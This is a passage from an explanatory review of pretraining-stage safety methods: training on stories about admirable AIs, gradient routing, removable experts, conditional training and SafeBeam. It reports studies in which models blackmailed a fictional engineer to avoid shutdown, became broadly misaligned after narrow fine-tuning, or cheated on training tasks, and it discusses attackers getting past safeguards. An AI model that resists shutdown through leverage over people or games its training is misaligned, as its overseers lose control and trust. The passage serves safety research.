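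OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI may make alignment more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. They also warn that such documents could make a model better at recognising tests. Either explanation would weaken the idea that a model simply imitates the AIs described in its training data.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues now attribute Claude's blackmail largely to pre-training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation involving tools the model relied on what it had learned about AI characters. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

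Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, so it is harder to attribute this result to similarity between the training data and the test. Anthropic has used these and related methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5.

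Anthropic has blamed the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). The evidence that training on good documents helps is stronger than the evidence that this text caused the blackmail. Such training might help whatever the cause, and the published experiments do not include a model trained without the stories about evil AIs.

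Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents in which Gemini has certain good traits, and on conversations that demonstrate them. Training on the conversations improved behaviour on all the alignment tests, and training on the documents improved it on most of them. But the team worked on the documents for many weeks before getting a positive result. Early models could list the traits when asked but still fail to show them in conversation.

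Anthropic found that its gains lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas the effects in OpenAI's experiment tended to fade. These findings are compatible because Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour and OpenAI's rewarded only skill. Anthropic also used documents that described a whole character and the reasons behind its choices, while OpenAI reused short scenarios written to match a set of test questions. Nobody has yet compared the two sets of documents using the same later training.

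### Imitation or reward?

Some critics doubt that stories about AI are the main danger. One reader of *Alignment Pretraining* argued that a capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to seek power, whether or not it has read about AIs that do. On this view, training on examples of well-behaved AIs might remove the early warning signs in weak models but leave the underlying problem in stronger ones.

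Geodesic Research, the non-profit behind the study, now considers long reinforcement learning a likely cause of misalignment in the most advanced models. It says replications of its work have already shown behaviour getting worse under such training. It has largely stopped doing full pre-training runs and instead uses mid-training to look for a starting point that later training will not easily spoil.

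Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four models showed this effect, and training on the aligned documents did not consistently protect against it. In a follow-up, Young and others at Geodesic trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents stating that AIs can misbehave in a special mode, marked by a new token, but behave well otherwise. They report that this can confine misalignment to the special mode.

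Even if stories about bad AIs harm models, the experiments give people little reason to stop writing about AI risk or to keep their work out of training data. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. O'Brien, who worked on both *Alignment Pretraining* and *Deep Ignorance*, says this is why the team did not make filtering a central recommendation. A model that has read nothing about AI risk would also be less useful to researchers and policymakers who work on it. In the discussion of Turner's essay, one reader favored keeping text out of training data and urged website owners to block the programs that collect it for AI companies. O'Brien thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real, but is unsure whether it is the most important risk.

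## How can architecture keep dangerous knowledge in removable parts?

When a data filter misses a virology paper, the model trains on it, and the gradient changes parameters throughout the network. Those parameters also store other knowledge, such as grammar and chemistry, so the developer cannot simply find the virology afterwards and delete it. Some researchers have therefore tried to control where the network stores dangerous knowledge. They reserve a small part of the network for that knowledge, train on all the text, and then delete the reserved part.

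### Gradient routing

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a general way to do this. The network makes its predictions on every example as usual, but as the gradient travels back through it, the researchers block the gradient at points that depend on the example. This lets them decide which text changes which part.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model on web pages. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the update reach only the weights that write to a single internal dimension in the middle of the network. After training, "California" was the word most closely tied to that dimension. The related words "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ranked near the top, although the researchers had restricted updates only for "California".

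The researchers then used gradient routing to remove knowledge from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The target was any story that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to some network layers, routed the target stories to them, deleted them after training, and fine-tuned the model very briefly on other stories to repair the damage. When every target story had a label, plain filtering made the target knowledge hardest to restore by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. Gradient routing also made the model perform worse on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

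The method worked less well in a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to one part of the model and then deleted that part. The loss on the papers behind the WMDP-Bio test rose by 1.69, but the loss on ordinary web text rose by 1.94, so the deletion had damaged the whole model. A little fine-tuning on web text repaired most of this damage. After the researchers had also retrained the model on two of the biology papers, its loss was still 0.18 higher on that subject than before the deletion, and 0.03 higher on web text. The model had therefore lost some of its knowledge of virology, but Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the method was hard to tune.

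### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues, a team that included Cloud, redesigned the method to do less damage and to let less of the target domain escape. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking, works as follows:

1. **Reserve a part of the network.** In each network layer of their largest model, the team set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the component that processes each token separately. Earlier research suggests that MLPs hold much of a model's factual knowledge.
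2. **Sort the text into three groups.** Text that a classifier confidently assigns to the target domain gets one label, and text known to be harmless gets another. Everything else stays unlabelled.
3. **Train on all of it, with a different rule for each group.** The table below gives the rules.
4. **Delete the reserved part.** After training, the team sets its parameters to zero.

| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that the update changes |
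|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | The whole network | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled as retained | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | The whole network |

The update rule from the first section gives labelled target text a mask *m* that is zero everywhere outside the reserved part. The rule for retained text trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part, as it will have to once that part is removed.

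The original method cut the gradient during backpropagation, which distorted the updates to the parts that were supposed to learn. It also let target text update some shared weights. Selective Gradient Masking avoids both problems by computing the full gradient normally and discarding the unwanted entries just before the update.

### Why missed text ends up in the right place

Target text that the classifier misses usually ends up in the unlabelled group, where it can change the whole network. The method is better than filtering only if such text still mostly changes the reserved part. Cloud and colleagues call this tendency absorption. In their explanation, labelled examples first build features in the reserved part that help predict the target domain. Those features also reduce the prediction error on similar unlabelled text, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same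 thing.

Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target domain. They turned off all the masks in a trained 64-million-parameter model and measured how strongly each kind of story would change each part of the network, relative to the size of its parameters. Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved part and English stories mainly changed the rest, as expected from absorption. However, in the rest of the network, updates from Spanish stories were only slightly smaller than updates from English ones, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish those parameters had learned. The team suspects that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

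To measure how much still escapes, they introduced a quantity called leakage. They first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve from the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish. They then trained a model with Selective Gradient Masking after hiding the labels of 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, this model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of the two numbers:

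$$\text{leakage} = \frac{N_{\text{equivalent}}}{N_{\text{missed}}} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067$$

The 144 million missed tokens therefore had about 0.7% of the effect they could have had. If a filter missed the same tokens, leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model would train on all of them normally.

In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text had no label. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with research on data poisoning, which found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed about the same as models grew. If documents missed by a filter behave like poisoned ones, the filter has to become more accurate as models grow, while absorption may become more effective.

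Spanish is an easy case, however. Most of its words do not occur in English stories, which encourages a network to process the two languages separately. Virology shares most of its vocabulary and reasoning with the rest of biology, so leakage could be much higher. Even with Spanish, the method left the model worse at English than filtering did. When the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish text, the final model was about as good at English as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training.

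### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

A harder test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the target domain. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens, 3.7% of which came from biology articles. They used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to assign each article to one subject. They did not add labelling errors, because these labels were already imperfect. For example, an article on a disease may be labelled as medicine but still explain a good deal of biology.

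They compared the method with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, the subjects most likely to contain biology. (These differ from the weak and strong filters in *Deep Ignorance*.) The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less compute, in per cent, an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A good method has a high penalty in the first column and a low one in the others.

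| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The negative numbers arise because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models had more steps on the remaining subjects. For Selective Gradient Masking, the penalty on general subjects was 5% or 6% of the training compute (the paper gives both figures). On biology, the gap between the methods is larger than it looks in percentages, because a 95% penalty is equivalent to a 20-fold slowdown, the measure used for token filtering, and a 99% penalty to a 100-fold slowdown.

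The middle column shows how absorption handles articles that mix medicine with biology, such as an article on a disease. The strict filter discards the whole article, so the model loses the medicine in it, while the weak filter keeps the article and lets the model learn its biology. With Selective Gradient Masking, the model learned more medicine than under the strict filter and less biology than under the weak one. At any given loss on the other subjects, its loss on biology was higher than with either filter. The pattern was similar when the team removed military history and warfare instead of biology.

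The method is less obviously the right choice for a developer. Switching from the weak filter to Selective Gradient Masking raises the penalty on biology from 95% to 99%, but it also raises the penalty on neighbouring subjects from 7% to 38%. A company that wants a model for doctors might reasonably keep the weak filter. Masking makes more sense where a few missed documents could be dangerous, or where the classifier is much worse than the one used on Wikipedia.

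Selective Gradient Masking was about as hard to undo as filtering. In the fine-tuning test from the first section, undoing the masking took 92 million biology tokens, the same as undoing the strict filter. Undoing the weak filter took 85 million, and undoing RMU took only 13 million. After the team adjusted for the masked model's poorer general performance, masking was still about as hard to undo as weak filtering. The masked model remained worse at biology than the strictly filtered one for the first 150 of the 350 training steps.

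All these models were too small to score meaningfully on WMDP, so the evidence comes from their losses rather than their answers to questions. Real dangerous text is probably also much rarer than biology text is on Wikipedia, which leaves fewer labelled examples to start absorption. Gradient routing can work in larger models, at least after pre-training. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to confine cheating on training tasks to removable parameters in models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

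### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Many large models already have parts that a developer could remove. In a mixture-of-experts model, each network layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts, selects the *K* with the highest scores, and combines their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

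Here *x* is the network's internal representation of the token, *E<sub>i</sub>* is the output of expert *i*, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the weight the router gives that output. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight per layer for each token.

In ordinary models, those experts mostly specialise in types of word, such as prepositions or proper names, rather than in subjects such as virology. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) showed this by grouping tokens according to the experts that processed them. A developer who wants to confine virology to one expert therefore has to create the division between subjects.

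Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, do this in models that have already finished pre-training. Their method, REX, has four stages:

1. They add eight new experts to each network layer. These are copies of the experts that text on the target domain uses more than general text does. They also weaken the originals.
2. They train the model further on target text and general web text. Target text can change only the new experts, and general text can change only the old ones. Two extra terms in the loss train the router to send target tokens to the new experts and other tokens elsewhere.
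3. They delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to what remains.
4. They put the new experts back, fine-tune the whole model to follow instructions, and delete them again before release.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on three open models, using the WMDP biology papers as the target text. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores in per cent, with 25% expected from guessing. The last three rows show the models after the same fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers.

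| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| The same RMU step alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| *After fine-tuning:* RMU alone | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| *After fine-tuning:* deletion and RMU, experts left out | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| *After fine-tuning:* deletion and RMU, experts put back and deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

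Deleting the new experts removed only between a sixth and a third of the models' above-chance accuracy. Most of the biology knowledge was still in the remaining parameters, and RMU had to suppress it. The main difference from training a model from scratch is that REX has to draw out knowledge that pre-training has already spread throughout the network, whereas Selective Gradient Masking keeps labelled target text from ever changing the rest of the network. When Jin and colleagues used the gradient-masking rule without their other additions, Intern-S2 still scored 68.4% after deletion, compared with 64.3% for the full method.

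The new experts held biology knowledge in particular. In one check on Intern-S2, the team deleted the same number of old experts at random, and the score fell only from 79.4% to 78.9%.

REX solves a problem that developers have with their own post-training, but gives weaker protection against tampering by others. It works best when the new experts are in place during fine-tuning, because they receive most of the updates related to the target domain, and removing the experts then removes those updates. Only the developer can do this, because the public model lacks those experts. Fine-tuning the public model resembles the second-last row, in which Qwen3.5's score returned to 63.0%. The fine-tuning data also contained no life science, so someone who trained the model on biology papers to restore the knowledge would probably get further.

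General ability fell moderately, with Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, the broad exam, dropping from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning. Biology and health questions made up 15% of the exam but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline across the three models, so most of the loss was in neighbouring subjects. When the target domain was cybersecurity, general ability fell less and the removal was more resistant to fine-tuning. Qwen3.5's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, and was 27.3% after fine-tuning.

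### Modules that form during pre-training

The alternative is to train a modular network from the start. *EMO* describes a way to do this without subject labels. In ordinary mixture-of-experts training, each token can use any expert. Wang and colleagues instead restrict all the tokens in a document to one shared pool of experts, which the router selects by averaging its scores over the document. A document usually keeps to one subject, so experts that are often used together come to specialise in that subject. Groups of experts formed for subjects including health, American politics, and film and music reviews.

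Researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters, about one billion of them active for any token, on a trillion tokens. It performed about as well as an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the same text, though slightly worse at mathematics. They then kept only the experts most relevant to each exam subject. The model lost about one percentage point with a quarter of its experts and about three with an eighth, while the ordinary model lost about 10 and 15 points with the same cuts. As few as five example questions were enough to identify the relevant experts.

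As a direction for future research, Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off experts in risky subjects such as biomedicine instead of filtering training data. Their experiments show that a small group of experts is enough for the model to handle a subject, but safety requires that the model cannot handle the subject without that group. A model could keep its best knowledge of viruses in the health experts and a weaker version elsewhere, and still do well in every test that *EMO* reports. Training on text about a risky subject can also change the attention heads and an expert that is always active, neither of which belongs to any group.

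Roland and colleagues use labels to get a stricter separation. In their design, each network layer has a large core MLP and a small module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module learns from every batch, but the core learns from only about half of them, chosen at random. When the model trains on general text, they sometimes switch on one of the modules as well, so the core learns to work with or without it. Switching a module off in the finished model removes the model's knowledge of its subject.

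The team tested the design with 800-million-parameter models and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Together these made up about 1% of the training text. The single modular model performed about as well as five separately filtered models, one trained on none of the subjects and four trained on one each, and used a fifth of the training compute. This result held in models of up to five billion parameters, though the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. An unlearning method applied after training also seemed to work, but fine-tuning the model on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect. Removing modules withstood this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

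With perfect labels, a simpler method did just as well. It trains an ordinary model on general text and then fine-tunes a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, for each subject. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once, while the modules worked together even though training had never combined them. Four modules therefore allow 16 versions of the model. The modules also removed more knowledge when half of the training text had no label. On the withheld subjects, the modular model predicted text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute, compared with 85% for the filtered models and those with adapters.

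That advantage over filtering agrees with the earlier results on absorption, but a model at the 60% level still retains a lot of knowledge, probably in part because the core also trains on general scientific papers and some of the target text. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains the difference but have not tested this directly, and they do not know why their modules combine better than adapters.

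A module for each subject is practical with four subjects and worked with 20 in a small test on children's stories, but it would not work for millions of separate items. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, criticise gradient routing for this reason, and because isolating each source can stop a model from learning what sources have in common. The second criticism applies less to Roland and colleagues' design, in which the core learns from every subject. Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia so that a developer could remove any one of about six million articles. Each network layer has 500 shared units, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines which 100 units in the pool are on for that article.

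A fact that appears in only one article tends to be stored in that article's own units, because the shared units receive conflicting updates from other articles. Once the article's units have learned the fact, the shared units have little left to learn. When the team switched off an article's units, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. In a separate experiment on the *Harry Potter* books, retraining reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than 10 steps, but the team's method resisted the same attack.

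This works for a publisher who wants one article removed, but less well for dangerous knowledge, since a laboratory technique that appears in a hundred papers would end up in the shared units and remain in the model. A developer could treat all of virology as a single source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with *Harry Potter*, but would first need to identify the virology text, which brings back the labelling problem.

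### Two versions from one training run

Each of these models has the dangerous knowledge until the developer deletes the removable part, so they can give the full model to vetted virologists or security researchers and the reduced one to everyone else. A developer who filters the data instead must either train a separate model for each group of users or let trusted users supply the missing documents. Supplying documents may not replace learning the subject in pre-training.

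This is only worthwhile if the full version is good at the subject, and in the first attempt it was not. In the Wikipedia experiment, labelled biology text could change only a tiny part of the network. Even before deletion, the model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, meaning that an ordinary model would have reached the same level with 15% of the training. Shilov and colleagues then enlarged the reserved part and let biology text change some shared weights as well. This cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, but deletion then removed less of the biology knowledge. The penalty after deletion was 88%, compared with 99% for the stricter first version and 95% for a simple filter.

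This trade-off seems hard to avoid, because the more the shared network can learn from target text, the better the expert version becomes and the more target knowledge the public version keeps. Other designs balance the two differently. In a small test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues' modular model was nearly as good on the subjects it kept as separately filtered models were. After instruction tuning, Jin and colleagues' full models scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on the WMDP questions than the original models with the same tuning, and deleting the experts lowered the scores by a further 11 to 39 points. Roland and colleagues leave open whether instruction tuning would weaken the separation created in pre-training. Jin and colleagues' results show that it did so only partly in their models, as long as the experts were present during the tuning.

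Someone who gets past the extra safeguards on Claude Fable 5 can reach everything its weights contain, but if a model's virology module has been switched off, getting past its safeguards exposes only what the deletion left behind. For open models, the developer would publish the reduced version and keep the removed part private. The full version still exists on the developer's computers, though, and a thief who took it would have the removed part too. As with filtering, a user could also put the missing information into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this.

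Cloud and colleagues suggest that a company could also monitor the reserved part while the model is running. If virology is confined to one place, strong activity there would show that the model is using that knowledge. This would require a fairly clean separation, which may never be possible for knowledge that serves both vaccine developers and attackers. Roland and colleagues also warn that the method would take considerable effort to put into production and would add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid.

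### Networks built to be readable

Researchers have also changed the architecture for another safety purpose, making it easier to see how a network works. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Each unit has few connections, and the part of the network that performs a simple task is about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. The OpenAI team traced how one model chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text, which takes 12 components and nine connections. They also worked out how another model matches brackets, and correctly predicted from this that it would fail on long lists. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse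 Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. A readable network could help a developer check whether knowledge of a deleted subject is really gone. But Gao and colleagues describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

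## How can the training objective mark good and bad text?

Filtering and removable modules both aim to leave dangerous knowledge out of the finished model. A developer can also keep the text and the network unchanged and change the loss, so that the model learns from bad text without learning to write it. The ordinary next-token loss can't do this because it treats all text alike. In the alternatives, a program scores the quality of each piece of text, and training treats the text according to its score.

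### Five alternatives to plain imitation

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five ways to use such scores. They split documents into segments (sentences in prose, lines in code) and gave each segment a score *R*, with higher scores for better text. In the table, *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the network gives to token *j* of a segment, given all the text before that token. The developer chooses the threshold *t* and the constants α and β.

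| Objective | Loss on a segment with score *R* |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation | $-\sum_j \log p_j$ |
| Filtering | As above if the document's average score exceeds *t*, otherwise zero |
| Conditional training | As for plain imitation, but with a "good" token in front of the segment if *R* ≥ *t* and a "bad" token if not |
| Unlikelihood | As for plain imitation if *R* > *t*, otherwise $-\alpha \sum_j \log(1 - p_j)$ |
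| Reward-weighted regression | $-e^{R/\beta} \sum_j \log p_j$ |
| Advantage-weighted regression | $-\alpha \sum_j e^{(R - V_j)/\beta} \log p_j + (1-\alpha) \sum_j (V_j - R)^2$ |

Filtering is included here because setting a document's loss to zero has the same effect as deleting it. Unlikelihood penalises the network for assigning high probability to bad text. If the network gives a token in a bad segment a probability of 90%, the penalty is 2.3 (times α), and at 1% it is close to zero.

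The two regression methods train the model to imitate all the text, but give better text more weight. The scores in this study were zero or negative, so reward-weighted regression gives a perfectly clean segment a weight of 1 and a worse one a smaller weight. Advantage-weighted regression compares the score with *V<sub>j</sub>*, the network's running prediction of that score, and gives extra weight to segments that score above the prediction. The second term in its loss trains the network to make this prediction.

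### How conditional training works on one sentence

Suppose that a web page contains the sentence "Only an idiot would buy bread there." A toxicity classifier gives it an 83% chance of being toxic, so its score is −0.83. If the threshold is −0.01, the sentence falls below it and the program inserts the "bad" token in front. The loss is then the usual one on the marked text:

$$L = -\log p(\text{bad} \mid \text{earlier text}) - \sum_j \log p(x_j \mid \text{earlier text}, \text{bad}, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

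At first the control token doesn't affect the model's predictions. The model might give "idiot" a probability of 2% after "Only an" with either token, a loss of 3.9 on that word. After training on many such sentences, the probability might rise to 10% with the "bad" token, which cuts the loss to 2.3, and fall to 0.1% with the "good" token. To get polite text, the developer puts the "good" token at the start and has the model continue.

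An ordinary model has to guess from the text alone which kind of sentence it is in. If a fifth of the sentences that begin this way are bad, its probability for "idiot" is a mixture of the two cases:

$$p(\text{idiot}) = 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021$$

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar decomposition to explain why prompts can make a model behave badly. Whoever writes the prompt influences the guess, so a few rude sentences can raise it from 0.2 to 0.9 and make the reply rude. The "good" token replaces the guess with an instruction. But the prompt still affects the 0.001, so an attacker keeps some influence.

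### What it achieved in small models

Korbak and colleagues tested the objectives on three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as names and phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows PEP 8, Python's style guide. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and scored these with the same programs that had scored the training text.

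Conditional training cut the average toxicity score to 0.0011, about one-thirteenth of the 0.0141 for plain imitation. Conditional training was the only method that offered one of the best available trade-offs between good behaviour and general ability on all three tasks. It also did slightly better than plain imitation at predicting the last word of a passage. Its texts were less varied, but not drastically.

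Conditional training and a perfect filter are meant to produce almost the same result, a model that writes as if only good text existed. But the conditional model trains on the bad text too, and can learn grammar and facts from it. This may explain why filtering, which came first or second on behaviour, lost more ability than any other method on two of the three tasks.

The exceptions are worth knowing:

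- When another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would produce toxic replies, unlikelihood training held up best by a wide margin. On personal information it was the least robust of the five.
- Filtering produced the code with the fewest style violations. It was also the only method to match plain imitation on HumanEval, a test of whether programs work, when the model had 100 attempts at each problem.
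- The two regression methods improved behaviour only slightly and reduced ability considerably.

Every model's replies kept getting worse through all ten rounds of attack, with no sign of levelling off. The scores also somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because the same classifier labelled the training text and graded the results. If the classifier misses some kind of abuse, the model can learn to write it under the "good" token and still score well.

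A single score also hides disagreement about what counts as good. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), a doctoral thesis, notes that the people who supplied preference judgements for two earlier projects agreed with one another only 68% of the time in one and 72% in the other. Such disagreement matters less when scoring phone numbers than when scoring, say, political satire.

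### Tests in larger models

Google soon used the idea in a commercial model, PaLM 2, which had control tokens for adjusting toxicity when generating text (Synced, 2023). According to Korbak and colleagues, Google got good results despite tagging only a fraction of the training text.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain, such as "en.wikipedia.org", in front of its text instead of using a classifier to label it. They trained models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters this way and repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test. When the text began with Wikipedia's address, these models were several times less likely to produce toxic output than a standard model without the address. Adding the address also reduced toxicity in a model trained without such labels, but by less.

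However, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained only on labelled documents did worse than an ordinary model when tested without labels, scoring 28.8% rather than 42.7% on a set of hard science questions. Gao and colleagues avoided this by removing the labels for the last 10% of training. The labelled model then matched an ordinary one trained on 50% more text.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that training with labels improved performance when a prompt was long enough for the model to infer the missing label, but worsened it when the prompt was too short. This suggests that labels can hurt because a model that always sees them in training gets less practice at inferring them. A developer who labels text for safety should therefore either include the "good" token in every prompt or train on some unmarked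 text too.

Two control tokens also commit the developer to one definition of "good" before training starts. Castillo and colleagues replaced them with 844 features, each a recognisable theme or style that a sparse autoencoder had found in another model. For each passage of about 256 tokens, a separate part of the network receives a list of some features the passage has and some it lacks. The part that generates text can read this list but cannot change it, so a prompt cannot directly rewrite it. The team also spliced together parts of different documents, which made the earlier text less informative and forced the model to rely on the list.

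The team trained a three-billion-parameter model this way and steered it towards 50 concepts, while an attacker added text to the request to remove the concept from the reply. The model kept 92% of the steering effect. Two stronger models that received the instruction in an ordinary prompt kept 26% and 19%. A fairer comparison is with Pythia, an older model of similar size that the team had fine-tuned to follow the same kind of instruction in its prompt. Pythia kept 85% under this attack. When the attacker could optimise the added input mathematically, Pythia kept only 33% to 42%, while the new model kept 81%.

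These concepts came from a general test of steering, so the results don't show that the model would refuse harmful requests. An attacker who could write directly into the network's internal activity removed most of the effect. Labelling enough text for a single training pass would also take about half as much computation as the pre-training itself. Labelling took only 5% to 10% of the team's computing budget because they reused the same text for nearly ten passes.

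### Warning tags and SafeBeam

*Safety Pretraining* trains the model to predict a tag for unsafe text, rather than to follow a control token at the front of a sentence. In passages that the safety raters had judged unsafe, a program inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at each word with a probability of 5%. Safe text never received the tag. The model learned to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives to the tag measures how unsafe the surrounding text is. The team also tried rates of 3% and 10%, but 5% led to the lowest attack success rate.

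SafeBeam uses this forecast while the model writes. It is a version of beam search, in which a program develops several possible answers side by side and keeps the most probable. At each step, SafeBeam does the following:

1. It extends every unfinished answer with each of the most likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, it checks how likely the model is to produce the warning tag next.
3. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities.
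4. From the rest, it keeps the answers that the model considers most probable, and repeats.

Suppose someone asks for a phishing email and there are four possible openings. The tag probability is 6% for "Dear customer", 5% for "Urgent notice", 0.2% for "I can't help" and 0.4% for "Phishing is a crime". SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are far more likely continuations, and continues with the others.

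The table shows attack success rates in per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Safety Pretraining*. The middle and right columns are both for the model trained on rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons.

| When measured | Ordinary pre-training | Safety pre-training | Safety pre-training with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After instruction and refusal training | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
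| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

SafeBeam cut the rate by more than half, both before post-training and after the mathematics fine-tuning. The same tags gave much less protection when the team added them only during fine-tuning.

The rule of discarding half the candidates is crude because it ignores how dangerous they are in absolute terms. It discards half whether all of them are harmful or all are harmless. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, SafeBeam used ten candidates, and generation also stopped whenever the model itself wrote the tag. A developer could then show a prepared safe reply.

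SafeBeam protects only those who choose to run it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can generate text without it and get the rates in the middle column.

### Rewarding safe continuations during training

A developer can also make this kind of selection during training, so that the finished model can generate text in the usual way. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) describe such an objective from Meta in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. They cut the training text into chunks of 128 tokens and gather several candidates for each: the original text, a version rewritten by a stronger model, and attempts by the model being trained. A judge, also a stronger model, scores the candidates for safety and quality. The training update then makes the model more likely to produce the best candidate and, in one version, less likely to produce the worst. Early in training the model's own attempts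 are poor, so the judge mostly prefers the original or the rewrite.

The rewriting model leaves an unsafe beginning as it was and changes only the chunk that comes next. This trains the new model to steer away from a bad start, which cleaning up the whole document would not do.

Further training of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with this method improved safety by 18.5% relative to ordinary further training. Training from scratch with the method gave a relative improvement of 14.4%. Because the method changes both the text and the loss, these figures do not isolate the effect of the objective. The method also adds a lot of compute over trillions of tokens, since it has to generate and judge several continuations where ordinary pre-training makes a single pass over the text.

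### Tying dangerous knowledge to a mark

A control token can change a model's tone, and it might also keep the model from revealing dangerous facts. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) tested this with a method called Token Inoculation. The method builds on inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for bad behaviour during training so that the model links it to the request and behaves well without one. Token Inoculation replaces the request with a special token, the mark, which the developer keeps away from users.

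They first need to find the hazardous sentences. They collected sentences with laboratory terms such as "plasmid" or "gain-of-function", and others with clinical terms such as "patient" or "outbreak". Software turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The direction from the clinical average to the laboratory average then serves as a scale of hazard:

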